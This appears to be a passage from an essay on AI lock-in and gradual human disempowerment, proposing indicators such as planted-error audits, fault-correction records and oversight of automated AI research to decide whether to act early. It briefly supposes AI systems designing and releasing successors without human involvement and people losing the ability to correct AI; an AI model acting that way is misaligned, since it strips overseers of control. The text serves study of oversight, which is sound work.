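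This argument shows that lock-in may be possible, not that it is likely. It assumes that people have learned to make AI pursue a chosen goal reliably, and that one institution dominates the world or the most powerful ones agree to preserve an arrangement. A global dictatorship could meet these conditions. Gradual disempowerment through competition might not, because companies and ministries would keep changing as they tried to outdo one another, but it could still shut people out of power permanently.

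Lock-in is also a reason to be cautious about acting early. If a country had adopted an unchangeable constitution in 1800 and had automated judges and soldiers to enforce it, women there might still be unable to vote. A law passed now to protect people from AI could preserve mistakes that nobody has noticed yet, so future citizens would need some way to amend it.

### Signs that would help decide

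Davidson and Sahoo disagree about whether people could still correct mistakes as AI took over more work, so the most useful indicators would be records of corrections. A government could track how often its departments discover that an AI system is doing harm, and how long they take to fix it or return to human decisions. RAND's proposed audits, which would track overrides and the time people have to decide, could supply some of this information.

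In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose similar measures for AI companies, which would track how much research spending goes to capital, whether capabilities are advancing faster than safety, and whether people's ability to oversee the research is keeping up. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become the slowest part of software development. The company could respond by hiring more reviewers, accepting the delay or reviewing less carefully. Only less careful review would mean that people were losing control, and a count of AI-written code wouldn't show which response the company had chosen.

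The table gives some signs that would favour one side or the other.

| What to watch | Favours waiting | Favours acting early |
|---|---|---|
| Known faults in AI systems that governments use | Departments fix them as quickly as before | Departments leave them because changing back costs too much |
| Deliberate errors planted in AI recommendations | Reviewers keep catching them | Reviewers catch fewer each year |
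| Trade between AI-run firms | It mostly supplies goods that people buy | It grows much faster than anything people buy |
| AI research without human involvement | People still set the goals and can stop the work | Systems design and release their successors unaided |
| Political reaction to lost jobs | Governments change course | Protests grow and policy stays the same |

None of these signs is conclusive. A department might leave a fault unfixed because it is trivial, and trade between AI-run firms could grow quickly for a few years while they built factories to serve people later. Several of these signs appearing in different countries at once would be much stronger evidence.

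Even someone who accepts Davidson's case for waiting has reason to start measuring now. His plan depends on people noticing the problem as it develops, and they would need earlier figures for comparison. For example, if nobody tests how many planted errors officials catch in 2026, people in 2036 won't be able to tell whether officials have become worse at catching them.
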